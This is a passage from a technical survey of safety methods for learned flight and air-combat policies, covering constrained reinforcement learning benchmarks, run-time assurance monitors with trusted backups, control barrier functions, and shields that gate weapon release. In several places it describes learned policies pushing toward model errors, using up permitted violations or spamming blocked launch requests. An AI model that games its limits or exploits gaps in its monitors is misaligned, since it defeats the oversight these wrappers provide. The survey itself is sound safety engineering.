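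Achiam and colleagues took a different route, known as CPO. Their algorithm changes the policy in small steps and, at each step, looks for the change that promises the most reward while keeping the predicted cost under the ceiling. They also proved a bound on how far over the ceiling a single step can go:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the size of the step, and ε is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from taking one action from the new policy. The bound is valid but very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so even an ε of 0.01 would allow a discounted cost 14 above the ceiling. The paper fairly describes its result as "near-constraint satisfaction", but the bound is too loose to certify an altitude floor.

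### How constrained methods did on benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare these methods on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor Safety Gymnasium. Simple simulated robots drive to goals or push objects while avoiding hazards, and other robots must keep to a speed limit. The usual limit on cost is 25 per episode, and episodes last 1,000 steps in the navigation tests of *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost, a robot can spend 2.5% of its time in hazards and still count as compliant.

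In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) reported that their algorithm, PCPO, averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than the best earlier methods. PCPO first improves the reward, then moves the policy back to the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. In the 2025 navigation tests, PCPO earned better returns than the newer method but failed to find a compliant policy, even with the ceiling at 25.

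The most informative recent test of hard limits allowed no violations. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared their own method with ten others on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, training each for 20 million steps from five random starting points. They measured the share of episodes with no violation and the "safe reward", which is the average reward per episode when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table gives both measures for five of the methods on four of the tasks.

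| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Car Goal | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% (7.5) | 68% (1.6) | 66% (1.4) | 98% (48) |
| CPO | 99% (0.96) | 86% (−1.3) | 82% (−0.73) | 99% (−3.8) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% (11) | 79% (0.09) | 75% (0.23) | 33% (1.3) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% (7.5) | 47% (1.3) | 45% (1.2) | 57% (18) |
| CUP | 75% (7.1) | 15% (0.95) | 15% (0.93) | 90% (34) |

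*Share of episodes without a violation, with the safe reward in brackets. Rewards are comparable only within a column.*

On the two goal tasks, which are the hard ones, every method either broke the limit often or did the task badly. CPO kept 86% of its Point Goal episodes free of violations, but its reward was negative, and in these environments a robot loses reward by moving away from its goal. CUP collected some reward but broke the limit in 85% of episodes. SB-TRPO, the paper's own method, had the best safe reward of the five methods on both goal tasks but still broke the limit in about a third of episodes.

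Averages over five runs also don't show how much the runs differed. TRPO-Lagrangian's 33% on Swimmer Velocity has a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, so some runs must have produced fairly safe policies and others very unsafe ones. An engineer who trains once doesn't know in advance which kind of policy will result.

The multiplier rule causes part of the problem because, with a cost limit of zero, J_C − d can never be negative and λ can never fall. If λ starts too low, the policy breaks the limit for much of its training, and if λ climbs too high, the policy stays overly cautious. When CPO cannot find a compliant policy within one step, it disregards reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest. With a limit of zero, it does this for much of its training and can get stuck on a safe policy without ever learning the task.

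SB-TRPO relaxes the requirement on each update, which must achieve at least 75% of the largest cost reduction available and can use the rest of the step to increase reward. The authors prove that an idealised version of the method eventually reaches zero cost, but the proof assumes a finite number of states and exact calculations. The 66% and 68% in the table were obtained with a neural network and estimates from samples. The authors attribute the remaining gap partly to problems that all of the methods share, such as noisy estimates and violations too infrequent to learn from, and they recommend pairing their method with safeguards at deployment.

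Wagner and colleagues also tested the looser approach by raising the ceiling for the older methods from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, those methods became significantly less safe, in line with the new ceiling, without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. So a policy may use up its allowance even when doing so earns little extra reward.

These percentages don't transfer directly to aircraft. The robots had to avoid many hazards detectable only through simulated lidar, while staying above a hard deck depends on one number, altitude, which the aircraft measures itself. The figures also come from the last 50 episodes of training, when the policies were still choosing their actions partly at random. Lockheed's final agent, trained with an ordinary penalty and a raised floor, lost none of its 300 test fights by going below the deck. The benchmarks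 show that setting the ceiling to zero doesn't produce zero violations, and that the methods that come closest often do so by not attempting the task.

### Limits on every step

Policies with the same average cost can differ greatly in how often they break a limit. Suppose two policies each spend 100 time steps below the hard deck over 10,000 fights, one in a single long descent and the other for one step in each of 100 fights. Both have an average cost of 0.01 per fight, but the second breaks the limit in a hundred times as many fights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes limits on expected cost, limits on the probability of a violation, and limits that apply in every state. Most engagement limits apply in every state.

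Several recent methods try to train policies directly to respect hard limits. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* replaces the total penalty over a flight with a smooth approximation of the penalty at its worst moment. A drone that hits a tree once in 1,000 steps has a very low average penalty even though it crashed. The approximation has to be smooth because the training method calculates how a small change in the policy would change the penalty.

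*Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) addresses another way that averages hide violations. One of its methods scores each state by how safely the aircraft is flying, with positive scores for safe states and negative scores for unsafe ones. If training averaged these scores, large positive scores at high altitude could cancel a few violations near the ground. The method therefore caps each state's score at 0.0001, so that very safe states offset almost none of the violations elsewhere. The paper compares its methods with Feasible Actor Critic, an algorithm that makes the multiplier depend on the state. The penalty for a risky command can then be high just above the deck and close to zero at 20,000 feet.

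These changes address the right problem, but they still rely on a network that has learned from samples, so a policy can respect the limit in every state the simulator visited and break it in one the simulator never reached. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, report better performance with tighter constraint enforcement than comparable methods, by keeping the policy away from the limit while it learns. Tighter enforcement still does not guarantee that the policy will never break the limit. Training with a wrapper in place can remove violations outright, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that this need not reduce the policy's final performance, but the guarantee then comes from the wrapper rather than from the policy.

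### Constrained training in air combat

Air-combat researchers have mostly used penalties. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, adds up separately weighted reward terms, including ones for altitude safety and duplicate missile launches, and a user can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025) describes small penalties for flying too low or too slowly at low altitude. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) subtracts a penalty when a drone leaves its mission airspace, but it also allows specialised agents to train on only part of the reward, so an agent might never learn the boundary. The barrier-function work on fixed-wing flight is the closest in this group to constrained training, but it concerns control of the aircraft, not combat.

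A constrained Markov decision process assumes an environment with fixed rules, which is probably an obstacle in self-play because the opponent is part of the environment. Each time the opponent improves, the same policy may break the limit more or less often, so training has to keep adjusting the multiplier. Another obstacle is that the policy does not fully control whether the limit is broken. A multiplier can increase the penalty for passing within 500 feet, but if the other aircraft causes the close pass, a larger penalty mostly teaches the policy to stay out of the fight.

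Neither obstacle rules out the approach, especially for the hard deck, where most violations depend on the fighter's own flying. A team could train against a fixed pool of opponents, including some that deliberately drag fights down to the deck, and set a separate limit on violations for each opponent. The multipliers for the opponents that drag fights down would settle at higher values than the others, a difference that a single average over all opponents would hide.

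## Run-time assurance for flight limits

Engineers use a run-time assurance wrapper when they need to guarantee that an aircraft will stay above a hard deck or inside a geofence.

Testing the policy alone would rarely be enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), reports that commercial aviation demands strict evidence about any failure likelier than about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating a rate that low by flying would take about three billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence, and the developers would have to start again whenever they retrained the network. Engineers can check a wrapper once and keep it when the network changes, because its guarantee does not depend on which policy it supervises.

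### A monitor and a trusted backup

The basic design is the Simplex architecture, which consists of an untrusted controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The untrusted controller normally flies the aircraft and can be a neural network or a human pilot. The backup controller can only perform simple maneuvers, such as leveling the wings and climbing, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. The monitor continuously checks the aircraft's state and switches control to the backup when the aircraft is about to leave the states from which the backup can still recover it.

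F-16s have carried one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since autumn 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a buffer. If the path touches the buffer, the system flies the recovery, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

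In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Hobbs and colleagues say this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. It does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. These exceptions all rely on a pilot who can take over. An aircraft flown by a learned policy would need some other protection in the same situations.

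To decide how early the system should act, engineers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled out when they felt they had to. The engineers measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. They did not consider an activation with less time than that a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a vertical dive at 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 1,000 feet in 1.5 seconds. The designers worried about acting too early because, as one pilot told researchers, a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

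### Why the safe set is smaller than the permitted region

The safe set leaves out states that are within the limits but already past saving, like that of the diving F-16 described earlier, which is too close to the hard deck to pull out. The same thing happens at a geofence, where a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and has to turn. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is

R = V² / (g tan φ)

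where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 m/s and 75 degrees of bank, R is about 1.7 km. An aircraft flying straight at a geofence moves one full radius closer to it before it is flying parallel, so it must start the turn at least 1.7 km away. It also needs time to roll into the turn, and in two seconds it covers another 500 metres.

The distance needed to turn away from the fence depends on the aircraft's speed, bank angle and heading. At 60 degrees of bank the turn radius is 3.7 km, and doubling the speed quadruples it. An aircraft that approaches the fence at a shallow angle of 30 degrees needs only about 230 metres at 75 degrees of bank. The boundary of the safe set therefore cannot be drawn as a line on a map, since the same point can be safe on one heading and unsafe on another.

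One limit can also shrink the safe set for another. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank takes 3.9 g. If the rules cap the aircraft at 4 g, it can hardly bank more steeply without losing height, so the radius of its level turns at 250 m/s is at least about 1.6 km. A 9 g cap would allow a radius of about 0.7 km.

The choice of backup manoeuvre also affects which states the monitor treats as recoverable. An F-16 in a vertical dive at 400 knots loses roughly 3,150 feet in a 5 g pull-out, nearly twice as much as at 9 g. If the trusted backup pulls 5 g, the monitor has to treat an aircraft 2,500 feet above the deck in such a dive as unrecoverable, even though a harder pull would save it. In a 30-degree dive at the same speed, a 5 g pull-out takes only about 470 feet.

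For a simple system, engineers can compute the whole safe set in advance. This soon becomes impractical for an aircraft with many changing quantities. They can instead check one state at a time by simulating the backup manoeuvre from that state and seeing whether it stays within the limits. Because the simulation cannot run forever, it has to end in the backup set, a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely, such as a holding circle well inside the geofence. A longer simulation reaches the backup set from more states, but its predictions become less accurate.

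### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives engineers a way to limit how fast the aircraft may approach a limit, so that they do not have to wait until it gets there. The function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The usual condition on the commands is

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Suppose h is the height above a hard deck and γ is 0.1 per second. With 1,000 feet to spare the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second, and with 100 feet to spare at up to 10. The margin can keep shrinking but never reaches zero. A filter built on this condition takes the policy's command, finds the closest command that satisfies the condition, and sends that one to the aircraft.

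The guarantee holds only if every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies the condition. Height alone fails this test because an F-16 diving at 600 feet per second with 1,000 feet to spare cannot slow its descent to 100 feet per second at once, whatever the filter commands. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls checking this property "notoriously challenging", especially when the aircraft's controls have tight limits.

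In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) tested a filter with a poorly chosen barrier function, which used the aircraft's position and velocity but left out its roll angle. The filter could change the aircraft's speed and pitch but could not make it bank, so when a simulated aircraft flew at a vertical geofence, the filter slowed it to a stop in mid-air. This satisfied the barrier condition because the simplified model has no minimum flying speed, but no real F-16 could do it.

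Molnar and colleagues fixed this with a function that included the rate of turn, and the filter then banked the aircraft away from the fence. The filter still had no built-in limits on the commands it could issue, so they tuned it until the commands stayed within reasonable ranges in simulation. They note that simply capping the commands would lose the formal guarantee.

Backup methods avoid the problem by starting from a manoeuvre that the aircraft can certainly fly. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that they construct a smaller set of states in which a safe command is guaranteed to exist.

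### The Guardrails method, step by step

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a backup method they tested on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can take flight commands from a computer. The computer repeats the method's four steps throughout the flight.

It first simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state. The manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever is shorter. The simulation uses a simplified aircraft model with eight quantities: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor (the g-force on the aircraft).

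Next, at each point along the simulated path, it calculates how far the aircraft is from every limit, such as the altitude floor, the ceiling and the geofence. The team expressed the distance from the geofence as a time to collision. The overall margin h is the smallest of these values, or the margin by which the aircraft reaches the backup set at the end, if that is smaller. A negative h means that the backup turn would break a limit or fail to finish in time.

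The computer then converts the margin into a weight between 0 and 1:

λ = exp(−β max(0, h))

The constant β sets how quickly the weight rises as the margin shrinks. Finally, the computer blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's or policy's command + λ × backup command

To illustrate how control shifts, suppose β is 0.5, the policy pushes the nose down with a 0.2 g command, and the backup commands 1.5 g.

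| Margin h | Weight λ of the backup | Load factor commanded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.21 g |
| 4 | 14% | 0.38 g |
| 2 | 37% | 0.68 g |
| 1 | 61% | 0.99 g |
| 0 | 100% | 1.50 g |

Far from the limit, the applied command is almost exactly the policy's command. At a margin of 1, the policy's push toward the limit is almost cancelled, and at zero only the backup controller flies the aircraft.

The blend needs no optimisation in flight, so it takes little computation. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) had already run a blend of this kind on a 10-gram microcontroller, and it kept a racing drone inside a geofence at more than 100 km/h.

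### What the two theorems promise

The method rests on two theorems. By the first, if the simulated backup turn shows a state to be safe, the aircraft can stay within its limits forever from there, because it can fly the backup. This assumes that engineers already have a backup set that lies entirely inside the permitted region and that the aircraft never leaves while the backup controller is flying it. The margins must also vary continuously with the aircraft's state.

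The second theorem shows that if the aircraft starts in the safe set, the blend keeps it there for all later time, whatever the pilot or policy commands. The aircraft can leave only by crossing the edge of the set, where the margin is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control there. The blend also stays within the aircraft's control limits as long as both original commands do, because it always lies between them.

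The second theorem requires the policy's commands to be continuous in the aircraft's state, although they may jump occasionally for other reasons. A neural network built from standard components meets this condition. PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent, would not, because its selector switches abruptly between networks. Engineers would have to smooth the switching or prove a version of the theorem that allows it.

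With a single geofence, the backup set can be straight flight away from the fence, since the aircraft will never meet it again. In an enclosed area, the aircraft would soon reach the opposite side, so the backup would have to end in something like a holding circle, which Hobbs and colleagues list as an option for fixed-wing aircraft.

Both theorems also assume that the model describes the aircraft correctly. The Guardrails model treats the aircraft as a single point with no angle of attack and ignores wind. A 50 m/s wind blowing towards the fence would carry the aircraft more than 500 metres further during the turn described above. The model also leaves out changes in airspeed. At 75 degrees of bank, an aircraft stalls at about twice its normal stalling speed, so a slow aircraft may be unable to fly the backup turn at all. Singletary and colleagues point out that filters based on much simpler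 models have worked on drones and legged robots, which is encouraging. But if a policy gains reward beyond a limit, training tends to push it towards the places where the model is wrong.

Researchers have since tried to relax some of these assumptions. For example, *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the guarantee to systems that have only an imperfect estimate of their own state.

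### Flights on the X-62A

The Guardrails team and the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

In one test, the pilot asked for far more than the 4 g maximum. In another, he started just below 21,000 feet and tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet, then dive through a floor at 18,700 feet. Guardrails kept the aircraft within both altitude limits and always left the pilot some control.

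The geofence test began with the aircraft heading straight at the fence. Guardrails gradually took over and banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried to roll hard towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft barely responded.

Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot flew towards the fence, turned away, then banked about 75 degrees and turned back towards it with the nose down. The aircraft reached the altitude floor at about the same time, and the pilot pulled hard to avoid it. Guardrails allowed the pull but capped the command at 4 g. In another test, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits for ten minutes.

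The aircraft stayed within its altitude and geofence limits throughout, but its load factor went outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced the g-limits by capping the command rather than by using the simulated backup turn, because in its model the load factor follows the command with a short delay and never overshoots. The real aircraft's response is more complicated, and it did overshoot. The team says a safety margin on the command or a better model of the response would solve the problem.

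The overshoot was small, but it shows how an aircraft can exceed a limit when the model is wrong and the filter has no margin. The altitude calculation used the same simplified response, but the floor held, probably because Guardrails began to intervene well before the aircraft reached it.

Fourteen test points are also too few to establish a low violation rate. Even if all 14 had tested the geofence, zero violations would be consistent with a true violation rate of 19%. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, which makes the record stronger evidence than 14 ordinary flights would be, but a human does this differently from a trained network.

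The paper presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI controllers, but no learned policy flew in these tests. The X-62A has flown under learned agents on other occasions. Singletary, the lead author, is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology for robots, so he has a commercial interest in the result. The paper's flight data include the overshoots and some unwanted oscillation, which suggests the team did not hide the problems. An independent test with a learned policy would still be more convincing.

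### A filter over a neural network

Molnar and colleagues tested a filter on a learned policy in simulation. The policy was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to hold a given altitude, heading and speed with the wings level. It flew a detailed model of the X-62A based on flight-test data. The filter was their improved barrier function, which could make the aircraft turn.

The simulated X-62A flew towards another aircraft, and the filter changed the network's commands so that the two did not collide. The filter used a much simpler model of the aircraft than the simulation did, so the result shows that it could tolerate some difference between the two. The simulation would also have stopped if the aircraft had exceeded limits on quantities such as angle of attack, roll rate or load factor. The team kept the aircraft within these limits by tuning the filter, but the theory did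 not guarantee that this would work.

This was a fairly easy test for the filter because the network was trying to fly straight and level and had no reason to get close to the other aircraft. A dogfighting policy like Falco, Heron's AlphaDogfight winner, would keep steering towards its opponent because it had learned that this wins fights. The filter uses the other aircraft's position and velocity, but a real opponent can turn towards the protected aircraft at the last moment. The paper's published settings use a collision radius of 30 metres, about a fifth of the 500 feet that the training rules require.

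### Switching or blending

Auto GCAS switches, while Guardrails blends. Switching is easy to understand and leaves the policy in full control until the last moment, but it changes the command abruptly. If the monitor hands control back as soon as the aircraft is safe, a policy that is still steering past the limit will immediately return the aircraft to it, and control can flip back and forth many times. Engineers can prevent this by making the backup keep control until it has met a further condition, as Auto GCAS does.

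To be safe, the monitor also has to switch when the aircraft is about to leave the set of states from which the backup can recover. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a common alternative, simulating the policy a few seconds ahead and switching if it would break a limit, can be unsafe. If the aircraft is flying at a geofence at 250 m/s, a monitor that looks five seconds ahead first predicts the violation when the aircraft is 1.25 km away, but the backup turn needs 1.7 km.

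That rule can be more cautious than necessary. A policy about to make its own nine-g turn could have waited until about 0.7 km from the fence, but the monitor would replace it with the gentler backup a kilometre before that point.

Blending avoids the abrupt change, and the Guardrails team chose it partly for the pilot's comfort. But it weakens the pilot's control before the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe set, and it can make the aircraft oscillate. Near the altitude floor, the pilot kept pushing down while the backup pulled up. As the aircraft rose, λ fell and the pilot's command counted for more, so the aircraft sank again and λ rose. This mild bouncing lasted about 50 seconds.

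The constant β controls part of this trade-off. The backup's share of the command stays below 10% until the margin falls to about 2.3/β, so doubling β halves the zone where the share is higher. It also makes the handover within that zone steeper, and a very large β is almost the same as a switch. Engineers have to choose β by hand.

van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, whose authors include two from the Guardrails team, tried to remove this guesswork. Their method calculates the smallest share of the backup command that still satisfies the barrier conditions at each moment. In a simple simulation, a blend with a fixed formula oscillated at the boundary while theirs did not. They also simulated it on a fixed-wing aircraft.

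Finding the safe command closest to the policy's, without requiring it to be a mixture with the backup, would interfere even less with the policy but takes more computing. For a model with n quantities, the standard backup method has to solve n + n² equations at each time step, or 72 for the eight-quantity Guardrails model. The simple blend needs only the eight that describe the aircraft's motion. Van Wijk and colleagues add that certification rules might exclude a program that solves a large optimisation problem in flight. Their own method falls between the two and replaces the optimisation with a formula.

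### The price of caution

A filter reduces performance because it stops the policy from using all of the permitted region. Consider a square training area 30 km on each side and an aircraft flying at 250 m/s straight towards the nearest edge. The filter must turn the aircraft away in about 21% of the area if the backup turn uses 75 degrees of bank, and in about 43% if it uses 60 degrees. The actual loss depends on where the fight takes place and which way the aircraft is heading, but an opponent who knows about the filter could increase it by driving the fight towards the edge.

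The backup manoeuvre may also be a poor move in combat. A steady level turn keeps an aircraft inside a geofence but makes it an easy target for an enemy behind it. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the filter several backup manoeuvres. The F-16's experimental system for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine. A common approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then fly it. Singletary and colleagues suggest making the bank angle depend on the distance from the geofence, which would smooth the turn.

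Present systems are cautious about intervening partly for the sake of human pilots. Guardrails left the pilot considerable control near the limits even though this contributed to the oscillations, and Auto GCAS avoids false alarms so that pilots will leave it switched on. Engineers could use a firmer filter with a learned policy, which feels no discomfort and cannot switch the filter off. They would still have to make sure that the policy could cope when the aircraft stopped following its commands, which may never have happened in training.

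Researchers have also trained the monitor itself to interfere less. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when to switch between an untrusted controller and a backup. They changed the reward so that any switching rule with a total reward of zero or more could not have broken the limit. In most of their simulated aircraft scenarios, the learned rule let the untrusted controller fly for significantly longer than existing methods did. The guarantee applies to their model, in which the same command from the same state always has the same result.

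A learned monitor can also turn a hard limit back into a penalty to be weighed against others. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a monitor for a six-rotor drone whose backup was to cut the motors and open a parachute. They restricted the monitor to a weighted sum of features such as velocity, wind and distance to the geofence, so that engineers could inspect it. It received a penalty of 1 for letting the drone leave the permitted area and a smaller penalty, α, for opening the parachute. If the parachute always kept the drone inside and α were 0.05, the best monitor would not open it while the chance of leaving was below 5%. Lowering α would make the monitor more cautious, but with any value above zero it would still be trained to accept some risk.

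## Blocking forbidden actions

The filters that protect an altitude floor adjust continuous commands, such as how hard to pull. Firing a missile is a yes-or-no action, so a wrapper can block it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such a wrapper, called a shield, from a written rule.

### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

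The engineer first writes the rule in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators for time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so

G(release → authorised)

means that at every step, a release requires authorisation. The method handles only safety rules, which say that something bad must never happen. A violation of such a rule shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "Return to base eventually" is not a safety rule because, however long the aircraft has been out, it could still come back.

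A program then translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed list of states that reads events one at a time and moves to an error state when they break the rule. In the paper's running example, a hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The automaton for this rule uses its states to track how many seconds have passed since the valve last moved.

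The engineer also supplies a coarse model of the environment. For the tank, it includes only the flow rates, which are up to 1 litre a second out and, while the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres a second in. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the policy has to learn to minimise. The model can be imprecise, but it must allow everything the real tank could do.

Finally, the program combines the automaton and the model into a game between the environment and the shield. On each turn the environment makes any move the model allows, then the shield's side picks an action. The environment wins if the automaton reaches its error state. To solve the game, the program works backwards from the error states. It marks them, then marks every state from which the environment can force play into a marked state, until there is nothing left to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, the discrete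 counterpart of the safe set. The shield allows an action only if it leads to the winning region whatever the environment does next.

The tank game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, although the capacity is 100. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and it can add up to 6 litres in that time if nobody draws water. A check on the current level alone would let the policy open the valve at 98 litres, and the policy might then have to either overflow the tank or close the valve too early.

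### Before or after the policy chooses

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. With a neural network, the list usually works as a mask that sets the probability of every forbidden action to exactly zero, which training alone seldom does. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Engineers can add one to a finished network because the policy needs no information about the shield. Miller and colleagues point out, however, that a policy shielded only after training may no longer be the best one available under the rule.

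Engineers who use a post-posed shield during training have to decide what reward the policy gets when the shield replaces a forbidden choice. They can penalise the choice, although Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still make forbidden choices. Or they can give the policy whatever reward the replacement earned, but then the forbidden choice carries no penalty and the best policy may well include it. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

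Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small grid worlds, a simulated car, the tank and the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In one grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the best score, so the penalties made it worse at the task without guaranteeing safety.

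### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the environment, the shield and the policy can never together produce a sequence of events that breaks the rule, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. The shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation.

The shield's guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is accurate. If water can in fact flow in at 4 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can take the tank to 105. Once the environment does something the model ruled out, the method counts the game as won for the shield, and the guarantee lapses without any warning to the policy. A combat shield's guarantee covers a hostile pilot, because the game already allows the environment's worst possible move, but only if the model includes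 everything that pilot's aircraft can do.

The other obstacle is the size of the shield's model, because each added quantity multiplies the number of states. An aircraft described by six quantities, each divided into 20 bands, has 64 million states. Adding an opponent described in the same way gives about 4 × 10¹⁵. The model only has to include the quantities that matter for the rule, which makes it much smaller for a firing rule but reduces it much less for a rule about separation.

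Shields are much harder to compute when agents cannot see the full state. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the problem into smaller models, builds a shield for each in parallel, and connects the shields by sharing information about states and actions. The US Air Force helped fund the work, as did a French research chair whose backers include Dassault Aviation, the maker of the Rafale fighter. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives each agent in a group its own shield. In its tests, the best combinations had no collisions and still let the agents reach most of their targets.

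Other shields accept a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software toolkit that calculates the risk of each action in each state and masks actions above a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. This suits environments with random events, where an absolute rule might forbid every action. But the threshold applies to each step separately, so the risks can add up. An agent that took a 1% risk at each of 100 steps would have about a 63% chance of an accident. For an environment with an adversary, the toolkit can instead assume the adversary makes the worst possible moves and set the threshold to zero, which is closer to what a hard limit requires.

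### A gate on weapon release

A shield on weapon release can be very simple. Suppose a fighter may fire only inside a permitted area, before a set time, at a distance of 5 to 25 km, and with an operator's authorisation for the particular target. The missile would fly 16 km to the target at an average of 800 m/s, which would take 20 seconds. The table shows the shield's inputs with 15 seconds of the permitted time left.

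| Condition | At release | At predicted impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation for this target | Valid for 60 more seconds | Valid for 40 more seconds | Pass |
| Distance of 5 to 25 km | 16 km | Applies at release only | Pass |
| Permitted area | Target 8 km inside, flying outwards at 250 m/s | Target 3 km inside | Pass |
| Time window | Closes in 15 seconds | Closed 5 seconds earlier | Fail |

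The gate blocks the shot even though every condition holds at release, because the missile would hit the target five seconds too late. A gate that checked only present values would allow the shot. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time frame and area, so the conditions must hold at impact. The water tank has the same structure, except that the delay comes from a valve that must stay open for three seconds instead of a missile that takes twenty seconds to arrive.

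Waiting would not help here, because if the fighter closes on the target at 400 m/s, each second of delay shortens the missile's flight by only half a second, and the impact comes half a second later. The gate also needs a margin for error in its predicted flight time. If a flight predicted to take 20 seconds could take three seconds longer, the window must have at least 23 seconds left.

The area check is harder because the target can turn during the flight. At 250 m/s it can cover 5 km in 20 seconds, in any direction. If the gate projected the target's path as a straight line, it would allow a shot at a target 4 km inside the boundary and flying inwards, even though that target could turn round and be outside the area at impact. To rule this out, the gate would have to block shots at any target less than 5 km from the boundary. The target in the table passes the check either way.

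Blocking a weapon release is easier than blocking a manoeuvre because the system can always hold fire, and holding fire never breaks a limit on firing. A fighter diving at the ground has no equally safe default, so run-time assurance must work out in advance whether a recovery manoeuvre still exists. A firing gate needs no backup controller or simulated recovery, and it cannot oscillate as a blended filter can. Refusing to fire may still lose the fight. The advantage would disappear if a rule required the system to fire, for example to protect another aircraft, because holding fire could then also be a violation.

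The gate can stop a missile only before launch, however. A filter that makes a slightly wrong correction near a geofence can fix it a fraction of a second later, but the gate can do nothing if the operator withdraws authorisation three seconds after launch or an airliner enters the area. Some weapons can be ordered to abort in flight or can disarm themselves, which provides a second check. In the example, a missile that disarmed itself when the window closed would keep to the time limit even if the gate had miscalculated.

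The authorisation must also be tied to a particular target and expire after a set time. If the operator's approval only unlocked the trigger, the policy could fire on the next aircraft it encountered. The gate also relies on the sensors to identify the authorised target correctly.

A gate that blocks forbidden launches does not train the policy to reach a position where a launch is allowed. *BVR Gym* (2024), a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, automates missile launch in its dogfight scenario, so the policy controls only the flying. At first, the agent's two missiles went unused because it did not get close enough to the enemy, and it was regularly shot down. If a policy does control launch and is not penalized for blocked requests, it may learn to request a launch constantly. The gate's conditions, though written as the outer limits of what is permitted, would then determine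 when the missile is fired.

### What a policy learns behind a wrapper

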